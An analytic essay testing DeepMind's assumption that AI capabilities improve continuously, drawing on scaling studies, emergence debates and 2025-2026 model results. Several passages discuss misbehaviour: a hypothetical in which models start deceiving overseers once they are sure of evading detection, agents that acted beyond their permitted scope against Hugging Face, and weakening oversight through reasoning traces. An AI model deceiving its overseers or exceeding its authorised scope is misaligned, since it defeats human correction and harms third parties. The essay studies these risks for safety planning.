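Owen (2024) extrapolated scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU, two broad collections of test questions, to models that had used ten times more computation. According to Shah and colleagues, the predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points. A lab that forecast a score of 60% might see anything from 40% to 80%. On MMLU, where guessing earns 25%, that 40-point spread is more than half of the range above chance. The result suggests that a leap from guessing to near-perfection on a broad test is unlikely, but it gives a lab only a rough idea of how wide its safety margin should be.

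Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, got much smaller errors. They trained 104 models, ranging from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and made their predictions in two steps. They fitted one curve that relates computation to log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A second curve relates log-perplexity, L, to the average share of questions that a model gets wrong:

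Err = ε − k·e^(−γL)

Here ε, k and γ are constants estimated from the smaller models. The share of wrong answers falls smoothly as L falls. By combining the two curves, the researchers predicted a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using one-twentieth of the computation needed to train it.

Errors on some individual tasks were much larger than the average. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the predicted error rate differed from the true one by 26% to 82%, depending on the training data. The choice of tasks matters even more. Gadre and colleagues started with 46 tasks and kept the 17 on which at least one model with only 154 million parameters had scored ten points above chance. This was a sensible way to avoid measuring noise, and they report that adding tasks near chance does not invalidate their results. But it excludes the tasks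 on which a new ability would be most likely to appear suddenly. Their largest model was also less than five times the size of GPT-2. DeepMind's one-sentence summary includes the one-point error and the 17 tasks but not how the researchers chose them.

The study that comes closest to measuring general ability is by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They took 77 public models from 21 families, a family being a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe, and compared their scores on eight benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, programming and other skills. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that account for most of the differences in a set of scores. One such quantity accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and three for about 97%.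 Ruan and colleagues interpret the biggest as general capability. Within a family, it rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

S = θ·log C + ν

Each tenfold increase in computation, C, therefore adds the same amount to general capability, S. This is very much what the continuity premise predicts.

But θ and ν differ between families, and a lab that changes its recipe in effect starts a new family. Ruan and colleagues could predict how stronger models would do on hard tasks from the models' scores on other benchmarks. Their predictions across families were much worse when they used computation alone, probably because some recipes get more out of each unit of computation. Once a lab has tested a model on easier tasks, it can use their method to judge what else the model is likely to be able to do. That would be valuable for safety, but the lab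 can't use the method before training to predict how capable a new recipe will make the model.

The studies also provide little evidence about post-training, the further training that turns a model that predicts text into a useful product. Gadre and colleagues did not consider it. Ruan and colleagues went further, predicting the gains from two methods of getting models to reason in steps, and predicting GPT-4's scores as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. But all this work began before OpenAI released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. Shah and colleagues cite o1 as a sign that AI is approaching expert performance. They acknowledge that academic studies usually change a model's scale and hold everything else fixed, and that improvements in post-training or in the software around a model might show larger jumps. A technique that outsiders discovered could even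 give users of an already released model abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

### Emergence and how researchers score it

The best-known evidence against smooth progress came partly from Google and DeepMind. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. Nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models, so a lab could have no warning of a dangerous one.

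Shah and colleagues answer that dramatic cases are rare. On most tasks where researchers have reported emergence, the jump is no bigger than 50 percentage points. They found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, including GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, a task from a contest to find tasks that trip up language models. Each of these two jumps followed an increase in training computation of about ten times or more. Shah and colleagues consider such large increases unusual, but Anthropic estimates that OpenAI used about 250 times more computation for GPT-3 than for GPT-2.

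Some apparent jumps also come from gaps in the data. If researchers test only five models spread over several orders of magnitude of computation, a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. Ruan and colleagues plotted many more models and found smooth S-shaped curves on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had classed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They could often use the results of models that did only slightly better than chance to forecast where the curve would steepen.

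Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the way tests are scored produces many of the jumps. Suppose a test gives credit only if a model gets all ten tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it will pass with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
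|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

If a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right and its errors are independent, raising its accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises its pass rate from about 11% to 60%. A researcher who counted wrong tokens instead would see the average fall steadily from two to a half, with no sign of a new ability. DeepMind reports that most of the possible cases of emergence in BIG-Bench involve either exact matching of this kind or multiple-choice accuracy, and that less strict measures give smoother trends.

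Other researchers dispute how much this explains. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test on two multiple-choice exams using two continuous measures: the probability a model gives to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. Both still improved abruptly once log-perplexity fell below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that changing the measure does not remove the jumps on tasks such as modular arithmetic. It also criticises the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to decide which tasks counted as emergent. Four successively larger models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of 8.5, below the cut-off, despite the 70-point jump between the last two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes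 the suddenness of emergence as contested.

If an ability appeared at a threshold in log-perplexity, a lab could predict when its next model would cross a known threshold, because log-perplexity falls predictably as computation grows. But the lab would not know where the threshold for a new ability lay until some model had crossed it. Shah and colleagues do not discuss the 2024 result in their account of emergence.

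However, they weaken their own argument by conceding that, even if other measures could have predicted past cases of emergence, "it is not clear that this supports the approximate continuity assumption". People usually care about the abrupt measure, because a program that nearly works is still broken and users discover what a model can do by trying to get whole tasks done. Researchers may also be choosing the smooth measure only after the jump has shown them what to look for. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is partly about what it means to have mastered a task, as well as about the mathematics of the score.

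This concession matters for safety because the harms that most concern DeepMind require complex plans, and a complex plan resembles an exact-match test. If an attack has ten steps and any mistake ruins it, the table applies unchanged. If it has 50 steps, reducing the error rate per step from 5% to 1% raises the chance of success from about 8% to 61%. A lab that measured single steps could predict this jump if it knew what the steps were, but a lab that tested only the whole attack would see a model that almost always failed, followed by one that usually succeeded. Real systems can notice and repair their mistakes, so the true curve will differ, but smooth progress on small skills does not guarantee smooth progress on large tasks.

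### Proposed mechanisms for a future jump

Past progress might be a poor guide if something about advanced AI makes a jump more likely. Shah and colleagues cite Grace and Paul Christiano, who each reviewed the arguments for such a jump and found them weak. One argument discussed in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* is that intelligence may depend on a single simple algorithm, so that whoever finds it gains enormous ability at once. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and large jumps have still been rare. Another argument is that a developer who has built one advanced system can quickly run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of any software, and that a new program normally replaces one that was only slightly worse.

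AI Impacts also considers the comparison between humans and other apes, on which Soares bases the sharp left turn. Evolution was not selecting for the activities humans turned out to excel at, so a developer who aimed at those activities directly might pass through many intermediate stages. AI Impacts finds none of the arguments convincing, but it stresses that many thinkers disagree and calls the question open.

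AI Impacts doubts an intelligence explosion because feedback loops are common and very rarely take over, but says it would reconsider if quantitative models suggested very fast growth. DeepMind can't use this reply, because Shah and colleagues cite such models elsewhere in their paper and find runaway growth plausible. In the simplest version, growth runs away if the returns to software research exceed 1. They report an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15, and a median above 1 for several other fields, though the difference from 1 is not statistically significant. Their defence of continuity therefore depends on counting automated research as an input.

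Shah and colleagues answer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in the same way. In 2008 Yudkowsky named five things that could make progress abrupt: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and unknown unknowns. Shah and colleagues agree that cycles and recursion, in which improvements feed back into the process that makes them, could speed up progress drastically over time. They expect all five to matter but none to cause a jump relative to inputs. For cycles and recursion, this follows from how they define inputs. Their definition doesn't rule out a jump from insight, since a brilliant idea may take very little effort or computation, so there they rely on their general argument about many subproblems.

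They take threshold effects most seriously. A model's reasoning might need to reach a certain level of coherence before a whole set of abilities becomes available "all at once". They point out that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning, only helps models above a certain size. Yet average performance with the technique improves smoothly, and the threshold is just the point where it overtakes ordinary prompting. They expect the effect to be minimal because many technologies have thresholds and jumps are still rare.

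Grace's findings give some reason to doubt this. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. In 1919 one could, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best passenger liner. Intercontinental missiles broke the speed record for delivering weapons in much the same way, and nuclear explosions require a critical mass of material. So thresholds played a part in at least three of the ten largest jumps. Grace also notes that someone who watched rocket speeds climb could have predicted the missile's jump, which fits DeepMind's advice to follow trends, as long as a lab follows the right ones.

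### Whether the assumption is safe to rely on

In *On Google's Safety Plan*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises DeepMind for stating its assumptions openly and accepts most of them, but he writes of continuity, "I do not consider this to be a safe assumption." He argues that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 already looked like fairly abrupt jumps from the outside, and he expects larger jumps once AI is improving AI. He also finds it unclear how large, frequent or general an advance would have to be to break the assumption, and how heavily DeepMind relies on it.

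One of the DeepMind paper's authors replied that the GPT models were firmly within the paper's definition of continuity, and that DeepMind intended its approach to cope with even larger jumps. The author suggested that a new release can look like a big jump to users even when its developer saw continuous progress, but granted that DeepMind could be wrong about jumps.

The reply makes the premise easier to believe, because the premise allows more than many readers would have guessed. It also makes the premise harder for outsiders to check. A developer can test partly trained models and smaller trial versions, but the public sees only the released models. If progress looks continuous only from inside a lab, governments, independent testers and others who must prepare for the next model may face the jumps that Mowshowitz describes.

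Mowshowitz thinks it is fine to plan mostly for continuous progress, but he says DeepMind also needs a plan for a sudden jump, with commitments made in advance about who can raise the alarm and what happens next. An assumption that is probably true can guide most of a research programme. A safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe, needs much stronger support because the whole argument fails if the assumption is false. Shah and colleagues offer evidence that large jumps are uncommon, which is enough to guide research but not enough on its own to support a safety case.

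### Where the evidence came from

OpenAI gives much less evidence than DeepMind, offering little more than a remark about steadily growing usefulness and its experience with GPT-2. Anthropic relies on scaling laws, which predict log-perplexity much better than they predict particular abilities.

Much of the evidence for continuity came from outside the labs, which would be surprising if commercial pressure had produced it. Ruan and colleagues worked at Stanford, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Gadre and colleagues worked mostly at universities, with some at companies and institutes outside the three labs. AI Impacts began its historical search in 2015, before any of the labs sold a chatbot. Google and DeepMind employees, by contrast, helped write the paper that made emergence famous.

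Commercial pressure could still have affected how DeepMind used the evidence. DeepMind leaves out how Gadre and colleagues selected their tasks, Grace's open question about effort, and the finding that tipping points remain under a different measure. All three omissions make the premise look stronger, as we would expect if DeepMind examined welcome evidence less strictly. But DeepMind also volunteered that the scoring argument may not support its assumption, and that the academic studies may miss jumps from post-training. Someone merely looking for a justification would have had little reason to include either point. Such omissions are also common when a long paper summarizes a source in a sentence, so they are weak evidence of bias.

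### From smooth capability to safe behaviour

All four of DeepMind's claims concern what technology can do. The studies behind them measure the height of buildings, the speed of ships and the accuracy of answers. None of them measures how well a method that made one model safe continues to work on a series of larger models. The closest evidence comes from TruthfulQA, one of Ruan and colleagues' eight benchmarks, which tests whether a model gives truthful answers. But Ruan and colleagues used the scores only as part of their measure of capability, and did not examine whether any method of safety training kept working as models improved.

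Shah and colleagues infer from continuity that they can test their safety methods as they go and detect assumptions that fail only at higher capability. This works only if the failures also appear gradually, or at least leave some trace in weaker models. Mowshowitz doubts that they will, because he expects behaviour to shift abruptly once a system is capable enough to make a new strategy worth trying. He also notes that a risk can grow continuously and then materialise all at once.

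Models could start deceiving their overseers suddenly even if their capabilities improved smoothly. For example, each model in a series might mislead its overseers only if it were at least 90% sure of getting away with it. If the chance of success rose from 70% in the first model to 80%, 88% and then 92%, the first three would behave honestly in every test and the fourth would not. The lab would see no jump in capability, and three perfect honesty results would give it good reason to expect a fourth. To anticipate the change, it would have to know that the models' honesty depended on the risk of being caught, and measure something like how well each model could deceive an overseer when instructed to try.

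## Whether progress in 2025 and 2026 stayed continuous

Most of the studies that DeepMind cites predate 2025, and the labs have since built far more capable models. Whatever the labs' motives for assuming continuity, the assumption can be tested against these models, because Shah and colleagues described the surprises they could tolerate. They could tolerate surprises that were not too frequent or too general, as long as no model went from hopeless to reliable at a task in one step.

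### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had set a record score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had set the previous record of 169 in September. Epoch had estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, a rate at which a five-point gain would take 4.3 months. Fable 5.2 was released just over two months after GPT-6 Astra, which put it roughly two months ahead of that trend.

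Other Epoch figures give somewhat different answers. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* cites an Epoch trend of 16.6 points a year, which makes the same step worth 3.6 months. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166. From that score, the step would be eight points, or nearly seven months at the slower trend, though the two scores may come from different versions of the index. On any of these figures, the step is far smaller than the one DeepMind wants to rule out, from current chatbots to a system that makes all human economic activity obsolete.

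The steps can look even smaller from inside a lab. Anthropic has its own version of the index, AECI, and in December it published scores for three models it had not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives 179.4 for Fable 5.2 and 186.3 for the best internal model, which dates from November. If Anthropic released that model next, the public would see a step of 6.9 points. Anthropic's staff already had a September model that scored 181.8, so their step was 4.5 points. This supports the DeepMind author's comment to Mowshowitz that progress can look abrupt to users and continuous to developers.

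Plotting an index against dates does not directly test the continuity premise, which is about progress relative to inputs such as computation. Progress could be continuous in that sense even if the plot bends sharply, because a lab may have trained its model with ten times the usual computation. The plot could also stay straight despite a jump, if a lab had an unusually good idea in a year when it spent less.

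The labs publish little about their inputs, but Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability. The amount of computation used in training is therefore a poor guide to how capable a new model will be.

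A defender of the premise can fairly reply that better algorithms come from research effort, which is also an input. But researchers usually measure an algorithmic gain by how much computation it saves in reaching a given performance. If they plot performance against "effective" computation, which includes those savings, the curve will be smooth almost regardless of what happened, because any jump in performance also counts as a jump in effective computation. A real test would have to measure the inputs separately, for example in researchers' hours and the cost of experiments.

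### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measure that comes closer to what scaling laws predict. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model acquires by learning to predict a very large body of data. He proposes log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts, as a shared metric, partly so that developers can agree on common limits. OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

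The scores fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for the newest models, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. If these are natural logarithms per token, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. That sounds modest, but the models at the lower end are the ones with expert-level cybersecurity skills and results on open mathematical problems. 机器之心 gives exact scores for several models, along with their AECI scores:

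| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

An unreleased OpenAI model from November scored 0.732.

Plotted against time, this curve bends sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI got from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra in about nineteen months, which would have taken more than six years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts would not have recorded this as a discontinuity, since the gain was spread over several models and amounted to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. But a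 safety team that had extrapolated the old line would have badly underestimated progress.

The bend may have a fairly ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed for about two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used up a compute overhang, meaning computing power it had not yet put into training. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but does not claim that it is definitely true.

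Anthropic's figures make it more plausible that OpenAI stalled and then caught up rapidly. Anthropic's scores are on a different scale, so only the trends are comparable. They fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.250 for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Fable 5.2 then reached 0.237 in November, a rate of about 0.022 a year. The rate for released models therefore hardly changed, although 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026. The rate roughly doubled if one includes the unreleased November model, which scored 0.225. If something had suddenly made pretraining easier for everyone, Anthropic's scores should have fallen faster than they did.

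Whether gw's story is compatible with the continuity premise depends on which input progress is measured against. Progress could be smooth relative to the computation that actually went into each model. Relative to research effort, which DeepMind also counts as an input, there would be almost no improvement for two years and then a sudden one. OpenAI's safety staff would have had little warning from log-perplexity itself, although they could have known that unused research and computing power were accumulating.

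Some of the bend may come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4 and may not have corrected for it, and that the test sample is small. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, because recent models train more heavily on code, which would improve their scores on a sample of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the bend. Ivanov tested open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web text and other material, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the results.

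### What log-perplexity leaves out

Anthropic replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The paper calls log-perplexity an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own curve, but argues that basing a limit on it has three drawbacks. Log-perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Developers could also make the score look worse at almost no commercial cost, since no customer pays for it. And a cap on pretraining would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

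Log-perplexity does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. This is its most important limitation for judging continuity, because anyone tracking only log-perplexity would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher on AECI. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is the weaker model. Three successive Claude Sonnet models all had a log-perplexity of 0.279, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

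The release of o1 was a large step. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist reports that the best ECI score rose about half as fast before mid-to-late 2024 as it did afterward, which puts the earlier rate at perhaps seven or eight points a year. If AECI points are similar in size, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 equaled about two years of progress at that rate, and OpenAI made it in seven months. The gain came largely from post-training, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that academic studies might miss larger jumps from that source. They wrote after o1's release and still judged continuity a reasonable assumption, which suggests they consider a jump of this size compatible with it.

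Ivanov estimated how much progress comes from outside pretraining by fitting a simple equation to 19 open-weight reasoning models:

ECI = a − b·L + c·t

L is the base model's log-perplexity, t is the release date in years, and a, b and c are constants. The fit gives c = 6.9, so models with equally good pretraining still gained about seven points a year, about half the overall pace of the best open-weight models. The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in scores, so leaps that pretraining and release date don't predict can account for little of it. But the sample contains none of the labs' closed flagship models, where a leap would matter most.

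The opposite mismatch appeared in 2026, when OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling much faster but its ECI scores did not speed up to match. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Benchmarks often let a model reason at length before it answers, so a model that has become much better at answering immediately might improve its score only a little.

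If that is right, the index has been smooth partly because it misses something that matters for safety. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that better pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter "even without using verbalized reasoning at all". OpenAI relies heavily on reading that reasoning to catch misaligned behaviour, and Pachocki says its ability to do so is diminishing. A model could stay on the ECI trend while its overseers became much less able to see how it reached its answers.

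### Sudden results in mathematics and cybersecurity

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Its score is from a revised version of the test, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

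Steady improvement could have produced this result. If the logarithm of the odds of solving a problem had risen at a constant rate over the fourteen months, the score would have passed through about 22%, 59% and 89% at intervals of three and a half months. It would have gained 37 points in the second interval and only nine in the last. OpenAI also built several models between the two that were scored, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are therefore not evidence that a model went from hopeless to reliable in one step.

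Unsolved problems are a harder case. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics by the time it launched. People have tried and failed to solve such problems, so many of them may lie just beyond the best human ability. If a model rises slightly above that level, decades' worth of these problems come within its reach at once, and its developer can set it to work on hundreds of them at the same time. The number of solved problems would then jump even though the model's ability had improved smoothly. Such a jump would also be very hard to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of log-perplexity.

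Astra was also the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI set this threshold in advance, and a model can cross it with a small improvement or a huge one. 李 reports that OpenAI announced the rating two days before it launched the model, so the company identified the ability before the public had access, as safety planning under the continuity premise is supposed to allow. But according to OpenAI, Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, so that test can no longer show how far the model is past the threshold or how large the next improvement will be.

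Each of these results is compatible with DeepMind's limit on the size of surprises, but together they are harder to reconcile with its limit on generality, because one model advanced in mathematics, cybersecurity and computer use at once. Pachocki says that OpenAI does not prioritise mathematical research, so Astra's success there was partly a by-product of general improvement. Astra's skills are only slightly uneven. Lee gives it 170 on the mathematical part of ECI and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. The six-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress at the trend rate. Shah and colleagues were counting on a model's other skills being too weak to turn a sudden gain into a completed task, but a five-month lag gives little protection against that.

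The limit on frequency is the hardest to judge. Reasoning models arrived in late 2024, Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining began improving rapidly in February 2026, and the results on open mathematical problems followed within months. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI, and expects further "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" in the next few years. Labs might manage four surprises in two years if they had time to adjust after each one, but the gaps have been getting shorter.

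Behaviour also improved abruptly in one case. After an incident in which its agents acted outside their permitted scope against the company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's work on the problem between the two models explains the improvement, but the size of the change shows that one model's behaviour can be a poor guide to the next one's.

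### AI that speeds up AI research

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing figures on how much AI contributes to its research. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI added that overall progress would probably not keep pace with these measures, because research has many bottlenecks.

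OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) followed in November and covered where the agents remain weak. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model).

This unevenness matters because the slowest part of the research process limits the whole. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − 0.46), or about 1.9, times as fast. With 79% of the work automated, it would go nearly five times as fast, and with 25%, only 1.3 times. The real effect will differ because a share of tasks is not a share of working time. DeepMind used the same reasoning about bottlenecks to argue that a breakthrough on one subproblem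 rarely causes a sudden improvement in the whole system.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses an investigation in which METR found that Anthropic's capabilities, measured by AECI, rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. METR concluded that AI automation is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued, though the public version of its report omits most of the evidence.

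Cotra calculates what it would take to double the pace of capability growth, which comes from more computation and better algorithms. If the two had contributed equally and computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed twice as much as computation, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments, which Cotra assumes matter about equally, so labour must speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times allowing for uncertainty. Because ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate is ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report.

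On that estimate, progress per month has doubled while progress per unit of research labour has fallen to about a fifth of its former level. This is easily consistent with DeepMind's continuity premise, that capabilities do not jump relative to inputs. It gives less support to OpenAI's hope that society will have time to adapt to each level of capability, since each level now lasts half as long.

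Others doubt that automation caused the doubling. nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have helped much, and suggests that Anthropic got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. On this account, each lab accelerates once and then its pace settles, whereas on Cotra's, the acceleration may lead to further acceleration. dprkay (2026) finds in *dprkay's Shortform* that METR's data also fit a substantial jump with the Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This reading is the hardest to reconcile with continuous progress because it includes a jump, although the Mythos models may also have used more computation.

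Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki expects AI to help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring and safety can improve. Such advances might amount to the new paradigm that Shah and colleagues excluded from their assumption.

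## Conduct that fits the commercial explanation

A lab's conduct can show which of its stated reasons matter to it. A lab guided by a reason should change course when that reason stops applying. If it carries on and gives a different reason, the first one probably had little influence on its decisions. Similarly, a commuter probably just likes driving if she says she drives because the trains are late, then keeps driving after they improve and says she needs the boot space.

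This test can mislead because a lab may have several good reasons for a decision and stick to it after losing one, or may change its reasons because it has learnt something. The test is most informative when a lab's stated reason implied that it should do something specific and costly, and the time came to do it. OpenAI faced such a moment when it could seek far more computing power, and Anthropic did when it foresaw that its own rules might require it to pause.

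### OpenAI's argument for hurrying

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman wrote for OpenAI in February 2023, called a gradual transition to a world with AGI "better than a sudden one". Altman thought the safest combination was short timelines, in which AGI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff, in which the first AGI takes a long time to lead to much more powerful systems. He argued that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely "due to less of a compute overhang", or unused computing power.

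*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (Hadshar and Lintz, 2023) gives the fullest version of the argument that hurrying now should slow things down later. Neither author worked at OpenAI or fully accepted the argument, but they tried to state it so that Altman would recognise it as his own.

They begin with the familiar argument that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer because governments and safety researchers can adjust to each model in turn. They concede that a slow takeoff in the distant future would be safer still, because everyone would have longer to prepare. But they think waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. In 2023 there were only a handful of frontier labs, all Western and most willing to admit that AI is risky, so coordination was easier than it might be later.

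Waiting also increases the computing power available. Suppose the first AGI needs one unit of computing power. A lab that has only two units when it builds that AGI can double the system's scale, then must wait for more chips. If the lab builds it ten years later, when computing power is 16 times cheaper, the same budget buys 32 units and the lab can immediately scale up 32-fold.

The argument also requires time during the takeoff to be worth more than time before it. Hadshar and Lintz think it is, because safety researchers could then experiment on very powerful systems, and because regulators usually act only after they have seen a technology. One of their readers guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the takeoff by three months. At that rate, hurrying is worthwhile only if a month during the takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand. Finally, a slow takeoff must be survivable,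 which depends on how hard alignment is. Hadshar and Lintz say they understand this part least.

If all this is right, a cautious lab might make the world more dangerous by slowing down. The leading lab might do best to use all the computing power it can get, even if that brings AGI closer. Releasing a powerful model could also be safer than holding it back. A company that wanted to scale and sell its models would welcome all of these conclusions.

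Another reader objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, so a lab cannot simply choose a slow takeoff. This reader imagined two equally likely worlds. In the first, a fast takeoff is possible and alignment is hard, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if labs hurry and 1% if they wait. In the second, overhangs matter and alignment is merely tricky, and the chance is 50% if labs hurry and 5% if they wait. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% if labs hurry and 3% if they wait. The numbers are invented, and hurrying comes out ahead only because the reader guessed that it makes survival ten times as likely in the world where overhangs matter.

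The argument that short timelines are safer drew suspicion from the start. In *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter found it reasonable enough to consider but would not have been surprised if it was a "post-hoc rationalization" of what Altman already wanted to do. Another pointed out that OpenAI had postponed GPT-4 partly to avoid accelerating the field, which is strange if the argument is right. The delay also suggests that OpenAI was not really acting on the argument, though in this case the company was more cautious than the argument called for.

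### The plan to build more chips

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was in talks with the United Arab Emirates and other investors to raise up to $7 trillion for making AI chips. In *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024), the journalist Garrison Lovely doubted that Altman would raise anything close to that, but wrote that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's global spending on chip-making equipment.

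Lovely argued that the plan contradicted Altman's reasoning. If the first AGI needs nearly all the available computing power, a chip shortage will hold its developers back afterwards. Altman's argument relied on this shortage to slow progress, but building more chips would reduce the shortage. Cheaper computing power would speed up AI without improving anyone's understanding of it. Lovely added that it would be good to hear if Altman had changed his mind about overhangs.

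Several people defended the plan in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of Lovely's article. Their best reply is that an overhang is dangerous because idle chips accumulate, but new chips arrive gradually and go straight into AI clusters, so developers discover problems as they scale. The commenter who made this point, who worked on AI chips, contrasted it with a world in which nobody invests in AI for 20 years while computing power becomes 256 times cheaper. A $7 trillion project would then cost about $27 billion, and somebody would eventually attempt it without experience of the steps in between.

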